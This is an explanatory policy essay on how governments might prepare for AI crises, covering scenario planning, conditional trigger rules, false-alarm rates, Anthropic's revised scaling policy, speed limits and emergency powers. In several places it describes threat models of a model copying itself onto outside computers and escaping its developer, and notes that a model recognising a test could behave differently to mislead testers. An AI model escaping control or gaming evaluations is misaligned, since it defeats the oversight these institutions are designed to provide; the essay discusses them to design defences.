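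The third step replaces an unanswerable question with one that people can often answer. Maven's Notebook's *Navigating the Unknown* (2023) gives the example of a coastal building. Engineers may not know how fast the sea will rise, but they can work out with high confidence how far it would have to rise to make the building useless.

The designers of the example agency can ask the same kind of question without a computer. The agency fails whenever a full test takes longer than 90 days. If each test needs 12 of its roughly 125 engineers and scientists, the agency also fails when an eleventh model arrives while ten tests are under way. The designers can see without a forecast that the agency would work in more possible futures with a longer delay or a reserve of outside testers.

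*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) reports that the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the dams in the western United States, began trying these methods in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. Seven states share the river and disagree about how to use it. Analysts tested the system against climate projections, reconstructions of ancient droughts, and different assumptions about demand and politics. Scientia's *Solving Long-Term Wicked Problems*, a sympathetic profile of the method's inventor, Lempert, reports that the study helped the parties agree on where the system was vulnerable and explore hundreds of ways to reduce water shortages. The states still had not agreed on who should use less water, and in November 2025 they missed a federal deadline to agree on how to share future shortages.

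Planners for AI lack the good model that the Colorado analysts had. Hydrologists know a great deal about how water moves through a chain of reservoirs, but nobody can calculate how a new AI ability will affect a regulator's budget or a company's honesty. Running a poor model ten thousand times would mostly repeat its mistakes, so the questions the Colorado analysts asked are more useful for AI than their simulations.

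Someone also has to decide what counts as an acceptable result. If any cost up to 50 is acceptable, licensing is robust in the invented table because it passes in all three futures. If the limit is 25, capacity does best because it passes in two futures and the others pass in only one each.

### Planning in stages on the Thames

A government can make its choices in stages. In a method called adaptive pathways, planners list the measures they might need and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They then estimate how long the next measure would take to build, start with steps that are useful on most paths, and keep later choices open while they watch for change.

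London's flood defenses are managed this way. The Environment Agency's plan, Thames Estuary 2100, ties upgrades to water levels and uses sea level projections to estimate when each will be due. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines come sooner but the required heights stay the same. One threshold concerns the Thames Barrier, whose gates close to keep high tides out of the city. Climate London (2021) explains that more than 50 closures a year on average would leave too little time for maintenance. The walls upstream must be raised before then so that the gates can stay open during more high tides.

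In *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency expects the Barrier to give enough protection against storms until around 2070, and lists seven options for what to do after that, including upgrading the Barrier and building a new one downstream. The agency intends to choose by 2040 because design and construction take so long. Keeping the options open until then costs money, because the agency needs rights to the land for every option and land in the area is in great demand.

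The Environment Agency monitors the Thames estuary every five years and updates its plan every ten. The first full update, described in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing the long-term option from 2050 to 2040. Planners also increased the time allowed for preparing the downstream upgrades from five years to ten to fifteen. The two options they had originally favored lost their lead because the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together.

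This is a good result for the method. The planners had been wrong by 15 years about the upstream walls, and they found out 27 years before the new deadline. Because they had not committed to either favorite, they could keep all seven options open. But the sea is easy to monitor because it rises slowly and anyone can measure it. Advances in AI come with much less warning, as Mythos showed in the spring of 2026.

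A pathway works only if the warning comes early enough to act on. If the example agency needs a year to hire and train a team of testers, and AI can acquire a dangerous ability in a month, the agency must hire the team before any sign of the danger. The agency can wait for a signal before using a legal power that its director can invoke within a day, provided the legislature has already granted that power.

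### A pilot for AI crises

In their August 2026 pilot, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried to work out which response capabilities a government should have ready for AI crises. They described many crises and asked what a government would have to be able to do in each, rather than which crisis was most likely. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers. Without forecasting how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency cut the model off.

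The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI used with biology, and AI used in cyberattacks. To avoid writing only the scenarios that came easily to mind, they picked three two-way distinctions for each class and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For loss of control, the distinctions were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Three distinctions give eight combinations per class, so there should be 32 scenarios in all, although the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The precaution was sensible, because an earlier American planning exercise had used 15 scenarios, 12 of them involving terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of response capabilities.

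Each response capability combined an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each scenario, raters first judged, yes or no, whether the scenario created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then used three-point scales to rate the capability's effectiveness and the harm it would cause. The ratings were kept separate so that a government could apply whichever decision rule it preferred.

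The team rated only 13 of its 65 response capabilities, each at most twice, and says it treats the results as tentative. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. Both were useful in many scenarios without causing severe harm. The exception was a rule that counted a capability only in scenarios where it could change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployment qualified in 32 percent, the highest share of any capability.

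Coordination may have scored well partly because the category is so broad. Almost any crisis requires officials to talk to one another, so a rater will rarely mark it as useless. The result still supports some easy steps, such as naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, but it doesn't show that a government with good coordination and little else could stop a crisis.

The results for loss of control are more worrying. Some of those scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with half of them might do little better than one with none. Governments also seemed less able to improvise for loss of control and concentration of power, where the gap between the capabilities needed and those a government could improvise was 62 percent and 57 percent. For biology and cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do some of the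 work, the gap was 38 percent and 36 percent.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. The ratings reflect the raters' own assumptions, especially about measures that no government has tried. Another team would have drawn up different scenarios, and the choice of scenarios affects the results even when each one counts equally. The method also identifies what governments need, but not what any particular government already has or when it should act. The UK's existing National Capabilities Assessment could compare these needs with what the government has.

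The designers of the example agency can use the method on a small scale by checking each possible preparation against their list of failures. Letting the director extend a delay by 60 days would help if the tests took too long, if a late budget left too few testers, or if the best engineers had resigned. A deputy with the power to sign orders would help only if the director were absent or ill. The extension helps with more of the listed failures, but a head of government who wanted to ruin a rival's company could also use it, whereas adding a deputy creates no new power to abuse. The designers could create the deputy's position immediately and hold back the extension until they had written limits for it.

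### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI policy as a whole. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI may bring changes as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will inevitably oversee it to some degree because it will have military uses, and that building the institutions to do so takes years.

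Most of their measures provide information or experts. Companies would report to the government on their most advanced models and publish less sensitive information, and auditors would check these reports and publications. The law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers. Governments would pay for much more testing, set security standards to prevent model theft, and hire more experts than they currently need. They might also keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies. Legislatures would let agencies update technical definitions, and Congress would not override state AI laws before deciding what should replace them.

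The proposal is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on such measures, because even a 5 percent chance of improving so large a transition would justify the cost. A careless legislature could use that argument to justify nearly any program with a small chance of helping. It also doesn't help decide which program to fund first, and the supply of people who can test frontier models is limited even if money is not.

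### The case for leaving AI to the market

The first alternative to this strategy is to rely on competition, voluntary standards and existing law. Its advocates can point to a poor record of regulating technology in advance. Winter and Bullock themselves mention the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete, and observe that the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has worked out better. They also accept that restrictions on nuclear power may have contributed to hundreds of thousands of early deaths by keeping dirtier energy sources in use. Existing law would still apply to AI, and a company whose model injured many people could face ruinous lawsuits.

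The market's advocates also object to merely preparing to regulate. They argue that an agency with hundreds of experts and a large budget will look for something to do, and that its powers will pass to whoever wins the next election. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the essay, admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new authority. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the US Federal Trade Commission, so the president can now dismiss its members at will. An American version of the example agency might therefore be unable to protect its director from dismissal.

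Winter and Bullock reply that nobody would leave the ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI becomes comparably dangerous, they argue, governments will step in, and those that have not prepared will probably do it badly. This argument is persuasive if AI does become that dangerous, but less so to someone who expects slow progress. Even in the invented table's slow future, though, building capacity costs only 5, so the market's advocates have to argue that the true figure is much higher.

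### The case for restriction now

The second rival is precautionary restriction, under which companies could not build or release the most powerful systems until they had shown them to be safe. The strongest argument for it is that a country can relax rules that prove too strict and recover much of what it lost, but it cannot undo a permanent loss of control over an AI system. It also seems fair to ask the companies for proof, since they know the most about their models and profit from releasing them.

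Winter and Bullock's own assumptions partly support this argument. If capacity takes years to build and transformative AI may arrive within a decade, the capacity may not be ready in time. A ban or a strict limit on training could take effect sooner.

They reply that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also prefer to assume that a new technology will do more good than harm, because most have. The first two points are serious, but the third is weaker because people can only draw that lesson from technologies they survived.

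Restriction also has a practical problem, because licensing requires at least as much expertise as the measures Winter and Bullock propose. An agency that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one can only refuse every application, approve them all, or guess. A legislature that wants licensing should therefore start by hiring testers, just as it would if it wanted to keep its options open. The two approaches differ mainly in what companies may do while the agency builds its expertise.

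### What capacity costs and whether it is enough

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the announcement from the institute where both work, makes the more careful claim that some safety measures slow innovation but a class of policies doesn't. Winter and Bullock's claim is partly true because of how the measures are selected, since one that burdened companies heavily would not belong on the list.

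Reporting requirements can place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock describe a rule proposed during the Biden administration that would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. They concede that audits are more of a burden, and that badly written whistleblower laws could help employees take trade secrets. Testing burdens companies little as long as they can release a model while the government tests it. But if an agency can delay a release for 90 days, as the example agency can, a company may lose much of its lead over a competitor.

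A government's option to regulate later also has an indirect cost, which the essay largely omits. Investors who can't tell when or how the government will use its new powers may demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere. Bullock argues the opposite, that companies may prefer a competent regulator to a panicked one if the public suddenly demands action. Both effects are plausible, but neither Bullock nor Winter measures them.

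In the invented table, if the lost innovation counted only when progress was slow, the cost of capacity in that future could rise from 5 to 45 before licensing tied with it under the regret rule. If companies lost the same amount in all three futures, adding 5 in each would be enough for a tie. It therefore matters whether the loss is really negligible, and a legislature should ask for evidence of this for each measure.

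Danger without warning is the harder case, and better information would make it less likely. Anthropic chose to restrict access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, but Winter and Bullock note that a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. With reporting rules and whistleblower protections, the government might get several weeks' notice of the next such model, which would put the country in the second column of the table instead of the third.

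Some dangers would still arrive without warning, and the government would then need the power to act at once. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because they fear that a government would use them against its opponents. They cite the US Department of War's use of such authorities to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. That is a good reason for caution, but leaving these powers out makes their strategy weakest where the choice between capacity and licensing is closest. If the pilot's result on loss of control is even roughly right, a government with excellent testers and no means of containing a model might do little better than an unprepared one. The figure for capacity in the last column would then be nearer 80 than 70, and licensing would have the smaller regret. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent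 and serious dangers are already appearing.

A legislature can narrow the gap by preparing the stricter rule in advance, as London's planners secure land for barriers they may never build. Under the example agency's statute, a company may release its model after 90 days unless the director blocks it. The designers could add a dormant rule that takes effect once certain evidence appears and bars anyone from releasing a model of the dangerous kind until the agency approves it. Companies would lose little while the rule was dormant, and the agency would not have to wait for a new law in a crisis. The designers would still have to decide what evidence should bring the rule into force and who should judge whether it had appeared.

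## Writing rules that take effect when a condition is met

The dormant rule suggested for the example agency would stop companies from releasing a dangerous kind of model once certain evidence appeared. That evidence is the rule's trigger, the observable condition that brings a contingency provision into effect. Since 2023, some AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. These if-then commitments are promises to take a stated measure once a stated trigger occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

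Conditional rules suit people who disagree about how fast AI will progress. Legislators who expect slow progress give up little by voting for a rule they think will never apply, and those who expect fast progress get the rule in time. But the agreement will break down if the trigger is so vague that the two sides can still argue about whether it has occurred.

### The parts of a working rule

A conditional rule has to specify what people will measure, who will measure it, what result triggers the rule, who declares that the result has occurred, what follows, how soon, and who can waive the rule. Leaving out one of these parts can make the rest unusable. The original US Constitution, for example, did not specify who could declare a president unable to serve.

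Suppose the designers worry about models that could escape by copying themselves to outside computers. Their draft might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Measurement | In a set of 20 trials on a sealed network, testers count how often the model copies itself to another computer and keeps running there for a day |
| Testers | The agency's engineers run one set and an outside laboratory runs another. If they disagree, a third team runs a set |
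| Level | Three or more successes in each of two sets |
| Declaration | The director signs within five days, or the deputy if the director is absent. If nobody signs, the rule takes effect anyway |
| Consequence | No company may release the model, or run it outside a sealed network, until the agency approves it |
| Deadline | The bar starts at once. The agency must decide on an application within 120 days |
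| Waiver | A panel of three judges may waive the rule for a stated period, with published reasons |

The draft leaves the director almost no choice about the declaration, because a director who wanted to do a developer a favor could otherwise leave it unsigned. The ban covers a company's own use of a model as well as its release, because a model that can escape is dangerous before any customer uses it.

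The deadline is harder to get right. If the company could release its model when the agency missed it, the draft would repeat the fault in the 90-day delay. If the bar on release continued, a hostile agency could ban a model by doing nothing. One compromise is to keep the bar in place but let the company ask a court to order the agency to decide. Stronger measures, such as shutting down a model that people already use, need their own limits.

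### False alarms

The level of three successes in 20 trials is a compromise between missing dangerous models and flagging safer ones. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed in one trial in five over the long run, and a safer one in one trial in 25. A single set of trials would flag about 79 percent of such dangerous models and 4 percent of the safer ones. Lowering the level to two successes would raise those figures to about 93 percent and 19 percent.

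When dangerous models are rare, a large share of the alarms from even a fairly accurate test can be false. Suppose the agency tests 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, with a single test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. On average, the test will raise 0.8 true alarms a year (80 percent of one) and 0.95 false ones (5 percent of 19), so about 54 percent of its alarms will be false.

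Nobody knows in advance how many models will be dangerous, and the same test can look excellent or useless depending on the answer.

| Dangerous models among 20 tested a year | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 0.16 | 0.99 | 86 percent |
| One a year | 0.80 | 0.95 | 54 percent |
| Five a year | 4.00 | 0.75 | 16 percent |

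If 54 percent of alarms are false, a company that complains to the legislature about a false alarm will be right more often than not. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. The agency's record may also look worse than it is, because a dangerous model that stays on a sealed network harms nobody, so its developer can always claim that the alarm was false.

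Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rates to confirm every alarm would greatly reduce false alarms. The agency could expect 0.64 true alarms a year and about 0.05 false ones, or roughly one false alarm every 21 years. Of all alarms, 7 percent would be false. But the agency would miss 36 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent, because a dangerous model could get through by passing either test.

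For this reason, the draft uses a third team to settle disagreements. Requiring two alarms out of three catches about 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags less than 1 percent of safe ones, so about 13 percent of alarms are false. This arrangement requires about 42 tests a year instead of 20. An agency that needs 12 engineers for each test would have to rely heavily on outside laboratories.

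These figures assume that the teams' mistakes are independent. If all three use similar tasks, they may all miss the same danger. A model that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it could mislead every team.

### Measures that go out of date

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor then vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then one of the most advanced reasoning models. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the full cost would have reached the threshold only if it were more than 16 times as high.

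A threshold based on computing power has a similar weakness, because models trained with little computing power keep getting more capable. The example agency's statute has this flaw too, because it sets a fixed size above which a company must give notice.

The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It largely lets a regulator define which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but the regulator can't change the Act's choice to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, according to Winter and Bullock, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new model, which must itself meet all the Act's requirements, or only a new version of the old one.

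Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency write and update such definitions, which it can do faster than a legislature can pass a new law. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 worked more like this. They think the cost threshold was probably added to reassure startups and others that the bill would affect only very large businesses. A threshold that officials can change offers much less reassurance.

The more serious objection is that unelected officials would decide which models count as dangerous, and therefore which companies the law governs, for a technology that may transform the economy. Winter and Bullock call the worry reasonable and add that delegating so much authority may raise constitutional problems. They would limit what the agency can decide and keep it responsive to Congress and the White House. But a president who wanted to punish a company could use White House oversight to press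 the agency to rewrite a definition to cover that company.

For the example agency, the legislature could set upper and lower limits on the size threshold for requiring notice. The agency could change the threshold within those limits, for all developers alike, unless the legislature objected within 60 days. This is slower than letting the agency change the threshold freely, and a sudden advance could still make the limits obsolete.

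### Promises that their makers can revise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In its original announcement, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

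On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a narrower one. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, with the 2026 version.

| Question | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When would the company stop? | It would pause training of a model that needed stronger security until that security was in place | It would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its rivals had strong safeguards that it had not yet matched |
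| What if a rival went ahead without safeguards? | It might lower its own, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act | It makes no promise to follow its recommendations for the industry alone |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and an outside trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from other companies' models |
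| What does the public see? | Summaries of tests and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. A RAND report, for example, had called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

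Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with tying the company "to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them, and ordered them not to untie him. Anthropic, however, could loosen its own commitments, since its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy and its own board approved them after consulting the trust.

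The company had made smaller revisions before. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. Two months later it activated the stronger safeguards known as ASL-3. Both revisions may have been sensible, but the company that made them was also the one bound by the rules.

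The policy did change what companies did. Anthropic says it drove the company to build better filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic seems to have kept the commitment where complying was manageable, but it revised the commitment before reaching the levels where complying might have made it lose its position. Those were the levels where outsiders most needed the commitment to hold.

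Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 says the company would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the policy does not cover. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November the company delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Outsiders could not have required this delay.

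A statute takes this decision away from the company. But the example agency's legislature could still repeal the rule by a simple majority in the week it first applied, and a large developer would ask it to. The waiver in the draft gives legislators under that pressure a smaller alternative to repeal.

### Disputes over whether the line was crossed

A regulator would have had the same problem with thresholds that Anthropic had. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

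The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was even harder to define. The February 2026 policy set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In April the company clarified that it meant overall progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. The company acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company, an agency and a judge could have agreed on all the facts and still each interpreted the February wording differently.

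One answer is to shift the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This settles what the company does but produces more false alarms. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest how much this kind of uncertainty matters. In a 2014 study by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, players decided how much to contribute toward preventing a shared catastrophe, which struck if the group's total fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold fairly precisely, groups often avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold could fall anywhere within a wide range, groups contributed too little and almost always failed. Mengesha argues that AI safety has the same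 weakness.

Suppose ten companies each spend $10 million on safety, and each will lose $30 million if their combined spending falls below $100 million. If they know the threshold, each company keeps spending, because cutting its share would save it at most $10 million and cost it $30 million.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from $50 million to $150 million, with every figure equally likely. Within that range, each extra million paid lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth $3 million to the ten companies together but only $300,000 to the one that pays. Each company therefore has a reason to stop paying, although all would be better off if they all paid. A single company gains by continuing to pay only if the range is narrower than $30 million.

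Players in such games don't know where the threshold is, whereas companies may know a published threshold but dispute whether a model has crossed it. The effect on a company is similar, though, because it is asked to accept a definite loss for an uncertain benefit that it would mostly share with others. Even when the threshold is certain, a company will accept that loss only if it expects the others to do the same.

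### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha proposes letting the parties see one another's plans. A public authority would run a Scenario Response Registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would write crisis scenarios for it. In one, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps.

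A developer might plan to ask the cloud provider to cut off the escaped model. The provider might plan to wait for a government order, and the government agency might plan to wait for a report from the developer. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they could waste the first day.

The registry would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. Some filings would stay confidential because they might reveal weaknesses to attackers or competitors.

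Mengesha lists several ways this could fail. Organizations might file detailed plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Everyone might relax because the plans exist. Companies might capture the panel to keep awkward scenarios out, or officials might use it to expand their authority. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, because vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and rivals.

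The usual objection is that nobody could enforce the plans. Mengesha replies that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, and that a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. This is a fair defense of the registry as a way to find mismatched plans, but a weaker defense of it as a way to make companies keep their word, because Anthropic revised its policy even though it was public. A bond would make breaking a promise more expensive, but someone would have to rule that the trigger had occurred before anyone could collect it.

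### Waiting by the calendar

A fixed waiting period avoids much of this argument, because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five elements for a US law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's wait could grow over time.

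If each generation of models must wait before it helps build the next, the length of the wait limits how many generations a company can build in a year, however fast the AI works. A 90-day wait allows at most about four, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26, which is hardly a limit. Even a long wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and a company could keep using its older models in the meantime.

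Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. One objection follows from Amodei's own views. He opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, yet a wait that binds only American companies would give foreign rivals up to three months with every generation. Shortening the wait would reduce this advantage, but it would also make the wait less useful.

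The rule would still need to define which models are new enough to count. It would also need to define what it means for one model to help build another, at companies where AI already writes much of the code. A developer could call a new model an update, much as companies under the EU's AI Act may be unsure whether a modified model is a new one. Inspectors inside the companies would make such mislabeling harder to hide.

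A fixed waiting period would also be as long for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, and 90 days would be too short for the example agency's engineers, who need 110 days for a full test. The legislature could make the wait last until the tests were finished, but then someone would again have to decide when they were finished.

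## Writing emergency powers and their limits

The example agency's dormant rule depends on trials, which take time. If a model has already copied itself onto other people's computers, or attackers are using one against hospitals, the government will want to shut systems down within hours. The legislature can grant the power to do this in advance or leave officials to improvise.

Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* that a republic with no lawful way to act fast must either keep its laws and perish or break them. He added that once people get used to seeing the law broken for good ends, someone will break it for bad ones. Granting emergency powers in advance is also dangerous, as Hindenburg's use of Article 48 of the Weimar constitution showed.

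The legal scholar Oren Gross suggested a third course in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Officials facing a catastrophe would break the law openly, then ask the public to approve or punish what they had done. This would leave no dangerous statute for the next government. But the approach is poorly suited to AI, because officials usually need a company to act for them. A cloud provider asked to cut off a large customer will want to know which law requires it to do so, since the customer can sue.

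### Who declares and who commands

The Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to deal with it. The Senate usually asked for a dictator, and one of the two consuls named him, by custom choosing someone other than himself. The dictator had a stated task, such as commanding an army or holding an election, and had to step down when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus won his war and went back to his farm after sixteen days.

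Romans appointed dictators for terms of up to six months dozens of times up to 202 BC, and as far as we know none of them seized permanent power, though most accounts date from centuries later. The office then went unused for 120 years, until Sulla revived it in 82 BC after taking Rome with his army. His term had no end date, and his task was to rewrite the constitution. He had his opponents killed before he resigned. Caesar held the office several times and took it for life in 44 BC. The six-month limit had worked when a dictator's soldiers went home after the campaign, but it could not restrain a general whose soldiers depended on him for money and land.

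The US Constitution allows the government to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during a rebellion or invasion, but it does not specify who can order the suspension. Abraham Lincoln suspended it himself in April 1861. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could do so, but Lincoln ignored the ruling, and Congress did not authorize suspension by law until March 1863.

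An AI agency's designers have to weigh speed against separating the authority to declare an emergency from the authority to use emergency powers. A director with both would face no check in the first hours. Requiring a second person's consent would provide a check, but it could delay the response if that person is asleep or on a plane.

### What an emergency may not touch

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, governments may restrict many rights in a public emergency, but they may never suspend freedom of thought or the bans on torture and slavery. Germany's 1968 emergency rules also protect the institutions that could end the emergency, by keeping the parliament and the Constitutional Court in place.

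Emergency powers over AI should also be limited to whether a model runs, and never extend to which opinions it may express. Otherwise, officials who can switch a model off could offer to leave it on if it answers political questions the way they want.

### Renewal and review

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes limits on emergency powers after terrorist attacks like those of September 11. The president could act alone for about a week, until Congress could vote. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require a 60 percent vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

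A governing party with 55 percent of the seats could carry the first vote alone but would need opposition support for the second. After roughly half a year, a group with just over a fifth of the seats could end the emergency. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold a majority on the committees overseeing it. He did not trust judges alone to provide that oversight, and the Supreme Court had upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944.

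The high thresholds are risky if the danger lasts. A fifth of the legislature might vote to end a justified emergency because a large developer employs people in their districts. The thresholds also give limited protection to an unpopular target, since 80 percent of legislators can agree to mistreat one company.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which takes a majority the first time and 60 percent after that. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the government declared a "state of disaster" instead, under an ordinary statute that let a minister renew it every month. It lasted two years, and the 60 percent rule never applied. A strict emergency clause does little if officials can get the powers they want from a looser law.

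Rules that require a government to publish its reasons and win a vote by a known date make it easier for the public to judge that government. These rules matter even if, as Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), legal limits seldom restrain an executive in a crisis and the main restraints are politics and public opinion.

### Do emergency constitutions help?

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. For *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions on how easily a government could declare an emergency and how much power it then gained. They compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters, where fast action ought to save lives. Among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and the association was stronger where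 emergencies were easy to declare. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

The study does not establish that broad powers cause deaths, because countries that grant them may also differ in other ways. A state with weak courts and a history of coups, for example, may both give its rulers broad powers and build poor housing. Statistical controls account for only part of these differences. Constitutions also change rarely, so researchers have few chances to compare a country before and after a change. The text is also an imperfect guide to what officials do, as South Africa's choice of statute showed. Still, the comparison does not support granting broad powers for the sake of speed.

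### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the US government used something close to an emergency power over AI without having written one. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing and sharing frontier models. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Just Security noted that it invoked no statute that could have supported one.

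At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

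The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, without public comment, that the company now needs a license to export something. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis novel and uncertain. One regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

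It was also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives answers but never the model itself, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers. Rozenshtein thought the authority was plausible, but he pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

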